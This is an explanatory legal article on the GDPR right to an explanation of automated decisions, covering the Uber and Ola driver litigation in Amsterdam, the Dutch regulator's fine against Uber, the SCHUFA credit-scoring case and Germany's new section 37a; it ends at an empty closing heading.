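# Court cases on the right to an explanation of automated decisions: SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the Uber and Ola drivers

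## What European law promises people subject to automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, and it entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lenders, phone companies and ride-hailing platforms all use software to make such decisions. A phone company's system may turn a customer down because a credit agency gave her a low score, or a platform may block a driver's account because its fraud software flagged him. Can these people find out why, and does it help them if they do?

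### How the provisions fit together

Article 22(1) gives a data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes, the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, breaks this into three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, it rests on automated processing alone, and its effects are serious enough. Losing a contract or a social benefit is a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involved.

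A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 widened that rule into a general right, but hardly anyone went to court over it. The GDPR kept the right and added explicit references to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or economic situation.

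The phrase "right not to be subject to" in Article 22(1) leaves open who has to act first. If people must invoke the right, a firm can let software decide about everybody and wait for objections. If the article is a prohibition, the firm needs a lawful ground before it starts. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in guidelines adopted in 2017.

The prohibition has broad exceptions, though. Under Article 22(2), a firm may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Credit, phone service and platform work all run on contracts, so firms in those trades will naturally rely on the contract exception. They then have to show that full automation was necessary, not just cheaper. Article 22(4) adds a stricter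 rule for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

Under Article 22(3), a firm that relies on contract or consent must give the person safeguards. At a minimum, the person can contest the decision, express their point of view, and have a human at the firm intervene.

These protections are of little use to people who don't know what happened, so Articles 13 to 15 give them a right to information. Article 13 applies when a firm collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies mostly do. In both cases the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must tell people, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and envisaged consequences for them. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same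 information at any time, including after a decision has gone against them. Drivers and credit applicants have gone to court over this right to an explanation. Article 12(1) requires the answer to be concise and in plain language. Recital 63 allows firms to protect trade secrets, but not to withhold all information.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads the three articles together and links them to Article 22(3). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that the main purpose of the information is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it effectively. People can therefore first learn the reasons for a decision, then challenge them, and may then get a different decision.

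### Why the explanation right hangs on Article 22

Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22 and requires firms to explain the logic "at least in those cases". If a firm's decisions fall outside Article 22, it can argue that it does not have to explain their logic. It must still provide a copy of the person's data, but a driver cannot learn from two years of trip records why the platform blocked his account.

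A company can argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an employee looked at the flag and confirmed it. It can also argue that the effect was minor because the driver lost a fare, not his livelihood. The data protection authorities tried to limit the first argument in their guidelines, which, as Rijo recounts, required human involvement to be more than "a token review". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human review behind some Uber deactivations to be little more than symbolic. Credit agencies could argue that they only calculate a score and somebody else decides. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the CJEU ruled out much of this defence, rejecting it for scores on which the firm receiving them "draws strongly".

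The claimant is still at a disadvantage, because only the firm knows who looked at the file, for how long, and with what power to overrule the software. A person may therefore need to know how a decision was made to qualify for an explanation of it. *Slave to the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) describes the law as restrictive, unclear or even paradoxical about when any such right arises, and on this point it is hard to dispute.

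The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold for some systems, because its right to an explanation applies even if software did not decide alone. Under Article 86, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that based a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must affect the person significantly and, in their own view, adversely. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. However, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules classifying those listed systems as high-risk apply, so it is unclear how anyone could use the article before then.

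Article 22 itself may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that the member states were discussing in March 2026 no longer appeared to contain this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. At that point the GDPR's original text still stood. The United Kingdom, which kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already loosened its rules. Since February 2026 its law has permitted significant automated decisions,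 subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data.

Someone who asks a firm for the logic behind an automated decision and gets no proper answer can go to court or complain to the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the GDPR in their country or region. Unlike the individual, the authority can demand all the information it needs for its work from the firm. If a case depends on what EU law means, the national court can pause it and ask the CJEU, whose answer is called a preliminary ruling. The CJEU only interprets the law, and the national court then decides the case.

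### The dispute over whether the right existed

For years legal scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all, because Article 22(3) and Recital 71 list different rights. Article 22(3) lists the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 adds the regulation's plainest promise of an explanation, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals only guide courts in interpreting the articles and are not binding by themselves.

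Researchers, government bodies and the press had nonetheless claimed that the GDPR would make explanations of algorithmic decisions mandatory. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disputed this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it made a particular decision. If a lender refuses a loan, "We weigh income, age and past defaults" describes the system in general, while "Your two missed payments in March took you below our threshold" explains the decision. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people could get the general description, which they called a limited "right to be informed", but denied that the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

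They had two good textual reasons. First, a right to an explanation of specific decisions had appeared in an earlier draft of the GDPR, and the legislators seemed to have left it out of the binding articles on purpose. Second, a firm gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, when there is usually no decision yet to explain, so the notice can only describe the system. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and the same words ought to mean the same thing.

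Selbst and Powles answered them the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They granted that no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, but wrote of Articles 13 to 15, "This is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not." They argued that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is normally not an engineer, so how much the firm must tell her depends on what she needs the information for. At a minimum, it should enable her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, and it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it.

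Wachter and colleagues probably had the stronger argument from the drafting history. But the CJEU interprets EU law by its context and purpose as well as its wording, and Selbst and Powles had the stronger argument from purpose. The court broadly took their side in 2025, when it found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). Wachter and colleagues had also raised a doubt about scope, which the ruling could not remove. Even a full right to an explanation reaches few people if few decisions meet the conditions of Article 22.

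### Whether an explanation is worth having

Supporters of the right value explanations mainly as a means of challenging decisions. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, makes the usual argument that people who cannot see how a firm reached a decision cannot spot errors or discrimination in it, and so cannot challenge it. BEUC also warns that the newer right under the AI Act could turn into "a purely formal obligation" unless regulators spell out what firms must provide.

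Edwards and Veale were more sceptical, and thought a right to an explanation might be the wrong goal. They argued that the explanations computer scientists can extract from a machine-learning model may not be the "meaningful information" the law requires. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they also noted that individual rights in privacy law have historically put an unreasonable burden on the average data subject, who has to notice the problem, write to the firm, understand the reply and then act on it. They feared a "transparency fallacy", the belief that receiving an explanation amounts to receiving a remedy. They looked instead to other parts of the GDPR that mostly do not depend on an individual complaint, including the right to erasure, the duty to assess risks before processing begins, and certification schemes.

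The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute took the criticism further in 2021, describing what she called "transparency-washing". She argued that large technology companies embrace transparency because it is a small concession that keeps public debate on procedure and away from how much power the companies have and what they should be allowed to do with it.

The sceptics have in mind cases such as a lender telling an applicant, accurately and in plain language, that her postcode lowered her score. Even then, Article 15 does not stop the lender from continuing to use postcodes.

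The charge is a little unfair to the GDPR, because Article 22(1) itself limits what firms may do, and the right to an explanation is attached to that limit. It is less clear how much the limit restricts firms, given its exceptions and the ways around the word "solely". Explanations can still be useful. A driver who learns that the platform blocked him for fraud because of a faulty location signal has something specific to dispute. The text of the regulation can't show whether this happens often enough to matter, but court cases are among the few places where we can see people try to use explanations this way.

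Winning such a case can mean several things. A claimant may receive a document with no information she can use, or may learn exactly what went wrong years after the contract or job has gone. A firm may pay what it owes one person without changing its software. It may also rebuild its process under pressure from a regulator while the person who complained gets nothing from it. Four questions distinguish these outcomes: whether the claimant got the information, whether they could use it to contest the decision, whether their own outcome changed, and whether the firm changed its practice.

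## The Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

In October 2020 four Uber drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon took the company to the Amsterdam District Court. Uber had accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. The drivers denied the accusations, and nobody had reported the alleged fraud to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. Van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that Uber suspected drivers of collecting cancellation fees by posing as both driver and passenger, and of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them.

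The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain their data, supported the claim. They also backed two groups of British drivers who wanted data from Uber and from Ola, an Indian-owned competitor. These drivers hoped to prove they were employees. If software assigned their work, monitored them and penalised them, that would be evidence that the company controlled them as an employer does.

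The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies control their driver data from the Netherlands, as ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* explains. The court rejected Uber's objections that drivers from Britain and Portugal had no right to sue there and that organising data requests collectively was an abuse of data protection law.

### The first judgments, March 2021

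The District Court decided all three cases on 11 March 2021 and rejected most of the drivers' requests about automated decisions.

The main dispute in the Uber data case was over ride matching. Uber's system groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best pairings, using location, direction of travel, traffic and other inputs. It also avoids pairing drivers with passengers who once gave them a one-star rating. The court accepted that the matching had some influence on drivers' work, but found the effect too small to fall under Article 22, so Uber did not have to explain it. The drivers did win access to their individual trip ratings, provided that Uber protected the passengers' identities.

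The Ola drivers did slightly better. The court found no significant effect on them from Ola's earning profiles, its detection of irregularities or its assignment of trips. But Ola's software deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and the court held that this was an automated decision because it affected what the drivers were owed under their contract. Ola had to tell them the "main assessment criteria and their role" in the decision. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, believed this was the first time any court in Europe had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR. They admitted that they, like many scholars, had expected the provisions to have no practical effect.

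The four deactivated drivers had the most at stake, but they lost because the court found that the decisions were not solely automated. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. As Gellert and colleagues point out, the drivers had not contested Uber's account, so the court concluded that humans had made the decisions and that no right to an explanation applied.

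The drivers could hardly have contested it in detail without Uber's records. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, their organisations objected that workers had to show they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency about those decisions.

Two of the four still partly succeeded under the ordinary right of access to personal data, which does not depend on Article 22. Uber had never specified what they had supposedly done. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary from a labour-information foundation, the court ordered Uber to show them the data behind the deactivations so that they could check it. It awarded no damages.

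### The reinstatement order that Uber did not contest in time

In April 2021 the press reported that the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, five of them British and one Dutch. This case was separate from the four drivers' claim, but the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) confuses the two, which makes the law look more favourable to drivers than it had proved to be in March.

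The order was a default judgment. The drivers won because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so nobody had tested their evidence against Uber's. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, dates the order to 24 February 2021, before the March judgments. The court declared that the deactivations were solely automated, annulled them, and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong?* (2021) put the compensation at more than €100,000 in total, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. Uber said it had not known about the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered".

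Uber planned to contest the judgment, but the outcome is unclear. Shortly before an appeal hearing in May 2022, the introduction to Brave New Europe's interview with the drivers' lawyer, *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*, still described the case as won by default.

One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla from London, lost his private hire licence as well as his Uber account. Uber suspected that somebody else had been using the account, which he denied, and it alerted Transport for London, which revoked the licence. He could then no longer drive for competing apps either, and took a lower-paid delivery job. In April 2021 a London magistrates' court gave him the licence back, and the chair of the bench criticised Transport for London for accepting Uber's evidence without investigating. This ordinary British licensing appeal is the clearest known case of one of these drivers recovering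 something he needed for work.

### The appeal judgments of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments covering the four deactivated drivers, six drivers seeking data from Uber and three seeking data from Ola. It reversed much of what the District Court had decided.

Uber described its fraud checks to the Court of Appeal much as it had before. Its software applied dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team then reviewed the case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts. This time the court wanted evidence that the review had affected the outcome. Uber did not make clear how the employees had influenced the decisions or what qualifications or knowledge they had. They worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers who won. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases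 in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The main change from 2021 was in the burden of proof. The District Court had accepted an unchallenged description of a procedure, but on appeal Uber had to show real human judgement in the individual case, which is a much more useful rule for claimants.

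Three of the four drivers won on this basis. The court held that losing access to the app affected them significantly and that the end of their contracts was a legal effect, so Uber had breached Article 22. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver lost because Uber's statement that a personal interview took place before the deactivation was not contradicted, which made human intervention plausible enough. Uber had also told this driver, unlike the others, what behaviour had led to the decision.

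The distinction is reasonable, because a driver who gets an interview can at least answer the accusation. But it also makes it easy for platforms to avoid giving an explanation. One conversation before the deactivation was enough to deny this driver the right to an explanation, though we can't tell from the conversation alone how much weight anyone gave to the driver's answers.

### Pay and work as automated decisions

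The other two judgments covered more of the drivers' daily work. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, listed what the court had treated as automated decisions across the three cases: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's reasoning on Uber's pricing. The court accepted that the pricing system, "taken as a whole", affected drivers considerably. Because Uber applied it to every passenger, it produced "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determined what a driver could earn.

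The court considered the fares together rather than one by one, which brought the system that sets a driver's pay within Article 22. Ola, too, had to explain its use of earning profiles and fraud probability scores, which estimated how likely a driver was to be cheating.

However, the court limited the right to solely automated decisions. It conceded that the Dutch text of Article 15(1)(h) could also cover partly automated ones, but preferred a narrower reading based on the English and French versions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) argued that the words "at least in those cases" could refer to automated decision-making in general, in both the English and Dutch versions. He pointed out that the Austrian supervisory authority had granted an explanation in 2020 without finding that the decision was fully automated. He conceded that the provision was badly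 drafted and the court's interpretation understandable, but preferred the broader Austrian one.

For drivers who did qualify, the court required the companies to disclose the factors that went into a decision and their respective weighting "at an aggregate level", with enough information for the driver to understand the reasons. A notice that software checks for fraud would clearly not be enough. Metikoš read this requirement as a duty to explain the actual decision, which Wachter and colleagues had argued the GDPR did not contain. The EU Court of Justice set its own standard for explanations two years later.

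Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Both concerns have some merit; a fraud rule, for example, works less well when everyone knows it. But the companies had withheld the information altogether, which the court found disproportionate. Dutch law allows a firm to refuse access only as far as this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, and Uber and Ola could have given partial information without exposing their systems. The court gave Uber one month to comply with the data judgment or face a penalty, according to a separate entry in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

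### What the drivers received

Three drivers now had a binding order requiring Uber to explain why its software had flagged them. Six months later they returned to court because they thought Uber had not obeyed it. On 5 October 2023 a District Court judge agreed in two of the three cases.

Uber had sent these two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, more information about the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but had told them nothing about the automated flags. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated at all. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information "deliberately", to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. It would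 owe another €4,000 for each further day, and the judge refused to cap the total.

The remaining driver lost because Uber had given an explanation that the judge found clear and, for the time being, sufficient. According to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), Uber explained that an automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned the driver a cancellation fee, the number of rides the driver had completed, and the ratio between the two over a given period. The rule signalled possible fraud because the driver had collected fees on a disproportionate number of rides in a short time.

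The driver also wanted to know the threshold. Uber replied that this would make "fraud with impunity to just below that ratio childishly easy", and the judge accepted the argument. The argument seems right about fraud prevention, but withholding the threshold limits what a driver can do with the explanation. A driver can check Uber's count against their own records, or argue that passengers really did fail to turn up, but cannot show that they were under the limit or that the limit was unreasonable. Still, these few lines are far more useful than an unexplained accusation of fraud, and Uber gave them without having to publish any code.

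It is unclear whether Uber appealed against the penalty ruling, how much it eventually paid, whether the other two drivers ever received their explanations, or whether any of the three got their work back. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database of platform work, records nothing after October 2023. At the time of the October ruling, three years after they sued, the drivers had established a right to learn why the software had flagged them, but two had still not received explanations. The orders reported in 2023 concerned information, and no court in this litigation had by then examined whether Uber was right to call the drivers fraudsters.

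In May 2025 the Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business, which handles complaints against multinational companies, found that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers' accounts fell short on transparency and grievance handling. Its findings do not bind Uber.

### The fine of August 2026

The largest known sanction came from a different complaint. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of Uber drivers in France to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Since Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

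In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It was the second-largest GDPR fine, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's supervisory authorities, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers and lists two breaches. Uber let software alone make decisions with serious effects, which breached Article 22, and did not tell drivers enough about this in advance, which breached Article 13. The fine therefore rests mainly on the ban on automated decisions and does not punish Uber for refusing to answer the Amsterdam claimants.

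The AP also looked at an earlier stage of the process than the Amsterdam courts had. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours, and the AP found that no human was involved in those blocks. A later review by two employees did not change this finding, because the driver had already stopped earning. The AP found the same for drivers with low customer ratings, some of whom the software had blocked permanently.

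Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber may have a stronger argument about the size of the fine, since the AP calculated it from the company's 2025 turnover, and appeals often reduce such fines.

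According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations, though its notice does not include a date or reason for the change. This is still better evidence of a change in the company's practice than anything that came out of the individual explanation claims. The drivers receive none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers request data about the decisions affecting them, said it was preparing a class action for compensation. Its requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation, so access rights contributed to the fine, but it took a regulator to impose it.

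WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a Dutch collective claim against Uber over automated pay-setting and ride allocation, brought on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The foundation used access requests to obtain data on completed rides and gave them to the economic consultancy Oxera. In a preliminary estimate, Oxera found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures and no court has assessed them, but an individual driver with only their own trip records could not have produced them.

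The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than the GDPR for this industry. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it requires the platform to give written reasons and review the decision on request. Its right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform could not avoid it by having an employee confirm the result. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and drivers generally cannot enforce them against a platform until their own country has done so.

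## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as a decision

The drivers knew which company had blocked them, but a borrower who is refused a loan may not know which company to ask, because one calculates her score and another turns her down. SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit agency, told one such borrower that it had not made the decision. Her case gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

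### One refused loan

In July 2018 a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which counted as a "significantly increased to high risk". If the score is read as a probability of repayment, it implies about a one in seven chance of default. TeamBank refused the loan. Yet OQ had no negative payment entries at SCHUFA and had met her mortgage commitments.

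SCHUFA scores applicants by assuming that they will repay as people with similar characteristics have in the past. For OQ it used a model built for TeamBank's easyCredit loans, which drew on the bank's own history of defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. A reliable borrower can score badly because of the group she is compared with, and she can't dispute the comparison unless she knows which characteristics put her in that group.

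OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

On 18 October 2018 she complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, SCHUFA's supervisory authority, who rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU on 1 October 2021. SCHUFA argued that the reference was inadmissible, partly because it had already given her enough information and erased the disputed score. The CJEU disagreed and gave judgment on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint. The court also confirmed that courts can fully review a regulator's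 decision on a complaint, which helps anyone whose regulator sides with the firm.

### The court's reasoning

The CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, starting with whether there was a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the concept was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.

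The court dealt with automation in a single paragraph, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. It looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank handled the application. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a loan officer reads it and signs the refusal. This puts loan applicants in a better position than the drivers in the Amsterdam cases, who had to argue about what Uber's employees in Kraków had done.

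For the third condition, a serious effect on the person, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. A score with that much influence at least affected the applicant significantly, so calculating it was itself a decision.

The court held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. The article's phrase "right not to be subject to" had left open whether someone had to invoke it. A score that meets the three conditions is therefore unlawful from the start unless an exception in Article 22(2) covers it.

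The court's most persuasive argument was that SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and the bank, which might owe her one, generally would not have the information. The court could have left banks to get the explanation from the agency, but it is simpler to put the duty on the company that has the information.

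### Two lenders, one score

The CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates a score of someone's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person.

Suppose SCHUFA gives two lenders the same score, 88%, for an applicant. The first lender refuses everyone below 90%, and its software rejects her. This lender has drawn strongly on the score, so SCHUFA has made an automated decision and must explain it. The second lender reads the score alongside her payslips, rent and existing debts. It often lends to people with 88% and turns down some with 95%. If it refuses her because her rent is too high, SCHUFA has probably made no decision, even though it did the same calculation, and doesn't have to explain its logic.

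Real lenders mostly fall somewhere between these two. TeamBank queried SCHUFA's special score for every application and used it at several stages, but it also checked income and debts, and argued that the score was one factor among many. When the case returned to Wiesbaden, the court still found the reliance strong enough, so considering other factors does not by itself take a lender outside the test. The court reasoned that a bank that commissions a special model because the standard score predicts its defaults poorly will naturally give that model's results a lot of weight.

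The first lender is a harder case if an applicant clears its cutoff with a score of 95% but is then refused because of her income. The lender relies strongly on scores in general, but her score did not cause this refusal. The CJEU did not say whether to judge reliance by the lender's usual practice or by the individual case. It also did not settle how strong the reliance must be. Its reasoning describes a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds more demanding than one a lender "draws strongly" on.

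Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomed the ruling but objected that a score's legal status now depended on how someone else later used it. Credit agencies must give notice of automated decisions under Articles 13 and 14 before they know how a client, which may be a bank, an insurer or an employer, will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit agency's score as a decision. This would be far easier to apply, though it stretches the word "decision" to cover scores that nobody acts on. American law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

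Applicants may also struggle to prove that the test is met, because they rarely know how their bank weighs a score. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a client who pays for an agency's service relies decisively on the score, unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025, headnotes). At least one other German court has required the consumer to prove this reliance. In October 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice sent four SCHUFA cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the decisive question is whether the firm based its contract decision largely on the score.

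### What went back to Wiesbaden

The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal, because a national law could still authorise it under Article 22(2)(b). The only German law that might do so was section 31 of the federal data protection act. It permitted the use of scores if the data were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and were not exclusively addresses. It also restricted which unpaid debts could count.

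The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because section 31 regulated the use of scores, whereas SCHUFA produced them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide but set strict conditions. The national law had to provide safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision. It could not override the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing or fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's rights. If section 31 did not meet these conditions, SCHUFA would have been breaching the prohibition unless the contract or consent exception applied.

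The Wiesbaden court ruled for OQ on the explanation in late 2025. PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November, while IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, gives 19 December. SCHUFA had to describe how it had used her own data, not just give general information, but it did not have to disclose its algorithm. According to PPC Land, it also had to rank the factors by influence and explain why 85.96% meant a high risk for someone with her record. The judges relied partly on the CJEU's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

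Neither account mentions a finding on section 31, so it is unclear whether the issue that could have made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful was ever resolved. The order required the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA but let the commissioner choose how, and it could still be appealed. More than seven years after the refusal, OQ had established that SCHUFA's answer was inadequate. It is not known whether she has since received a better one, and the ruling did not require TeamBank to reconsider the loan.

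### Section 37a

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, replaced section 31 before it became clear whether the section was valid. The government had proposed a new section 37a in a 2024 bill, citing the SCHUFA judgment, but the governing coalition collapsed before the bill passed. The next government's coalition parties added a version of section 37a to a consumer credit bill, which parliament passed on 17 April 2026 (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). Section 37a took effect on 20 November 2026.

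The new section covers both making and using scores, which removes the Wiesbaden court's main doubt. As printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, it bans several kinds of data from the calculation:

- addresses
- age, sex and name
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- sensitive data such as health or ethnicity

Anyone who makes such a score must, on request, disclose the personal data and criteria used, the weighting of those that influenced the score most, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. They must keep this information for a year. The retention rule matters because SCHUFA had erased OQ's score while she was still suing over it.

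The wording of this duty does not mention how strongly a lender relied on the score. If the courts read the wording literally, German consumers can get an explanation without first proving how much the lender relied on the score. But the section as a whole is framed as an exception to Article 22, so a court could limit the duty to scores that fall under that article.

The same act closes much of the gap by placing duties on lenders. A lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a credit agency's report must promptly tell the applicant this, what the report contained, and which categories of data it took into account. If the lender's credit check for an ordinary consumer loan involved automated processing, the applicant can demand a clear explanation of its logic and a review by a person. OQ had neither of these rights in this form in 2018.

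It is less clear how thorough the reviews will be. In the cost estimate in its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the legal affairs committee expected about 20,000 people a year to challenge their scores and allowed 15 minutes for each challenge, including fetching the data and writing the reply. This is only a rough budgeting assumption, but 15 minutes, though enough to correct a mistaken entry, is hardly enough to reconsider whether a statistical comparison suits a particular person.

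In February 2026 Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to the section's complete ban on address data and said the draft failed to create legal certainty. The committee answered that the old rule on addresses was based on an underestimate of the risk of discrimination. It added that the word "exclusively" had made the rule easy to evade, because a firm could add one other item of data and keep using the postcode.

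The credit agency CRIF had gone further, calling parts of the earlier draft contrary to EU law in its lobbying entry *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). The SCHUFA judgment gives this objection some support, since the CJEU held that member states may not add their own conditions to the grounds on which private firms normally process data. The committee tried to avoid the problem by stating that section 37a is not itself a ground for processing data and only lifts the prohibition in Article 22. It will probably take another court case to settle whether that works.

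The far-right AfD party argued that, because consent remains a separate exception, lenders could offer better terms to applicants who let them use the banned data. Someone who needs a loan would find it hard to refuse such an offer.

### What SCHUFA changed

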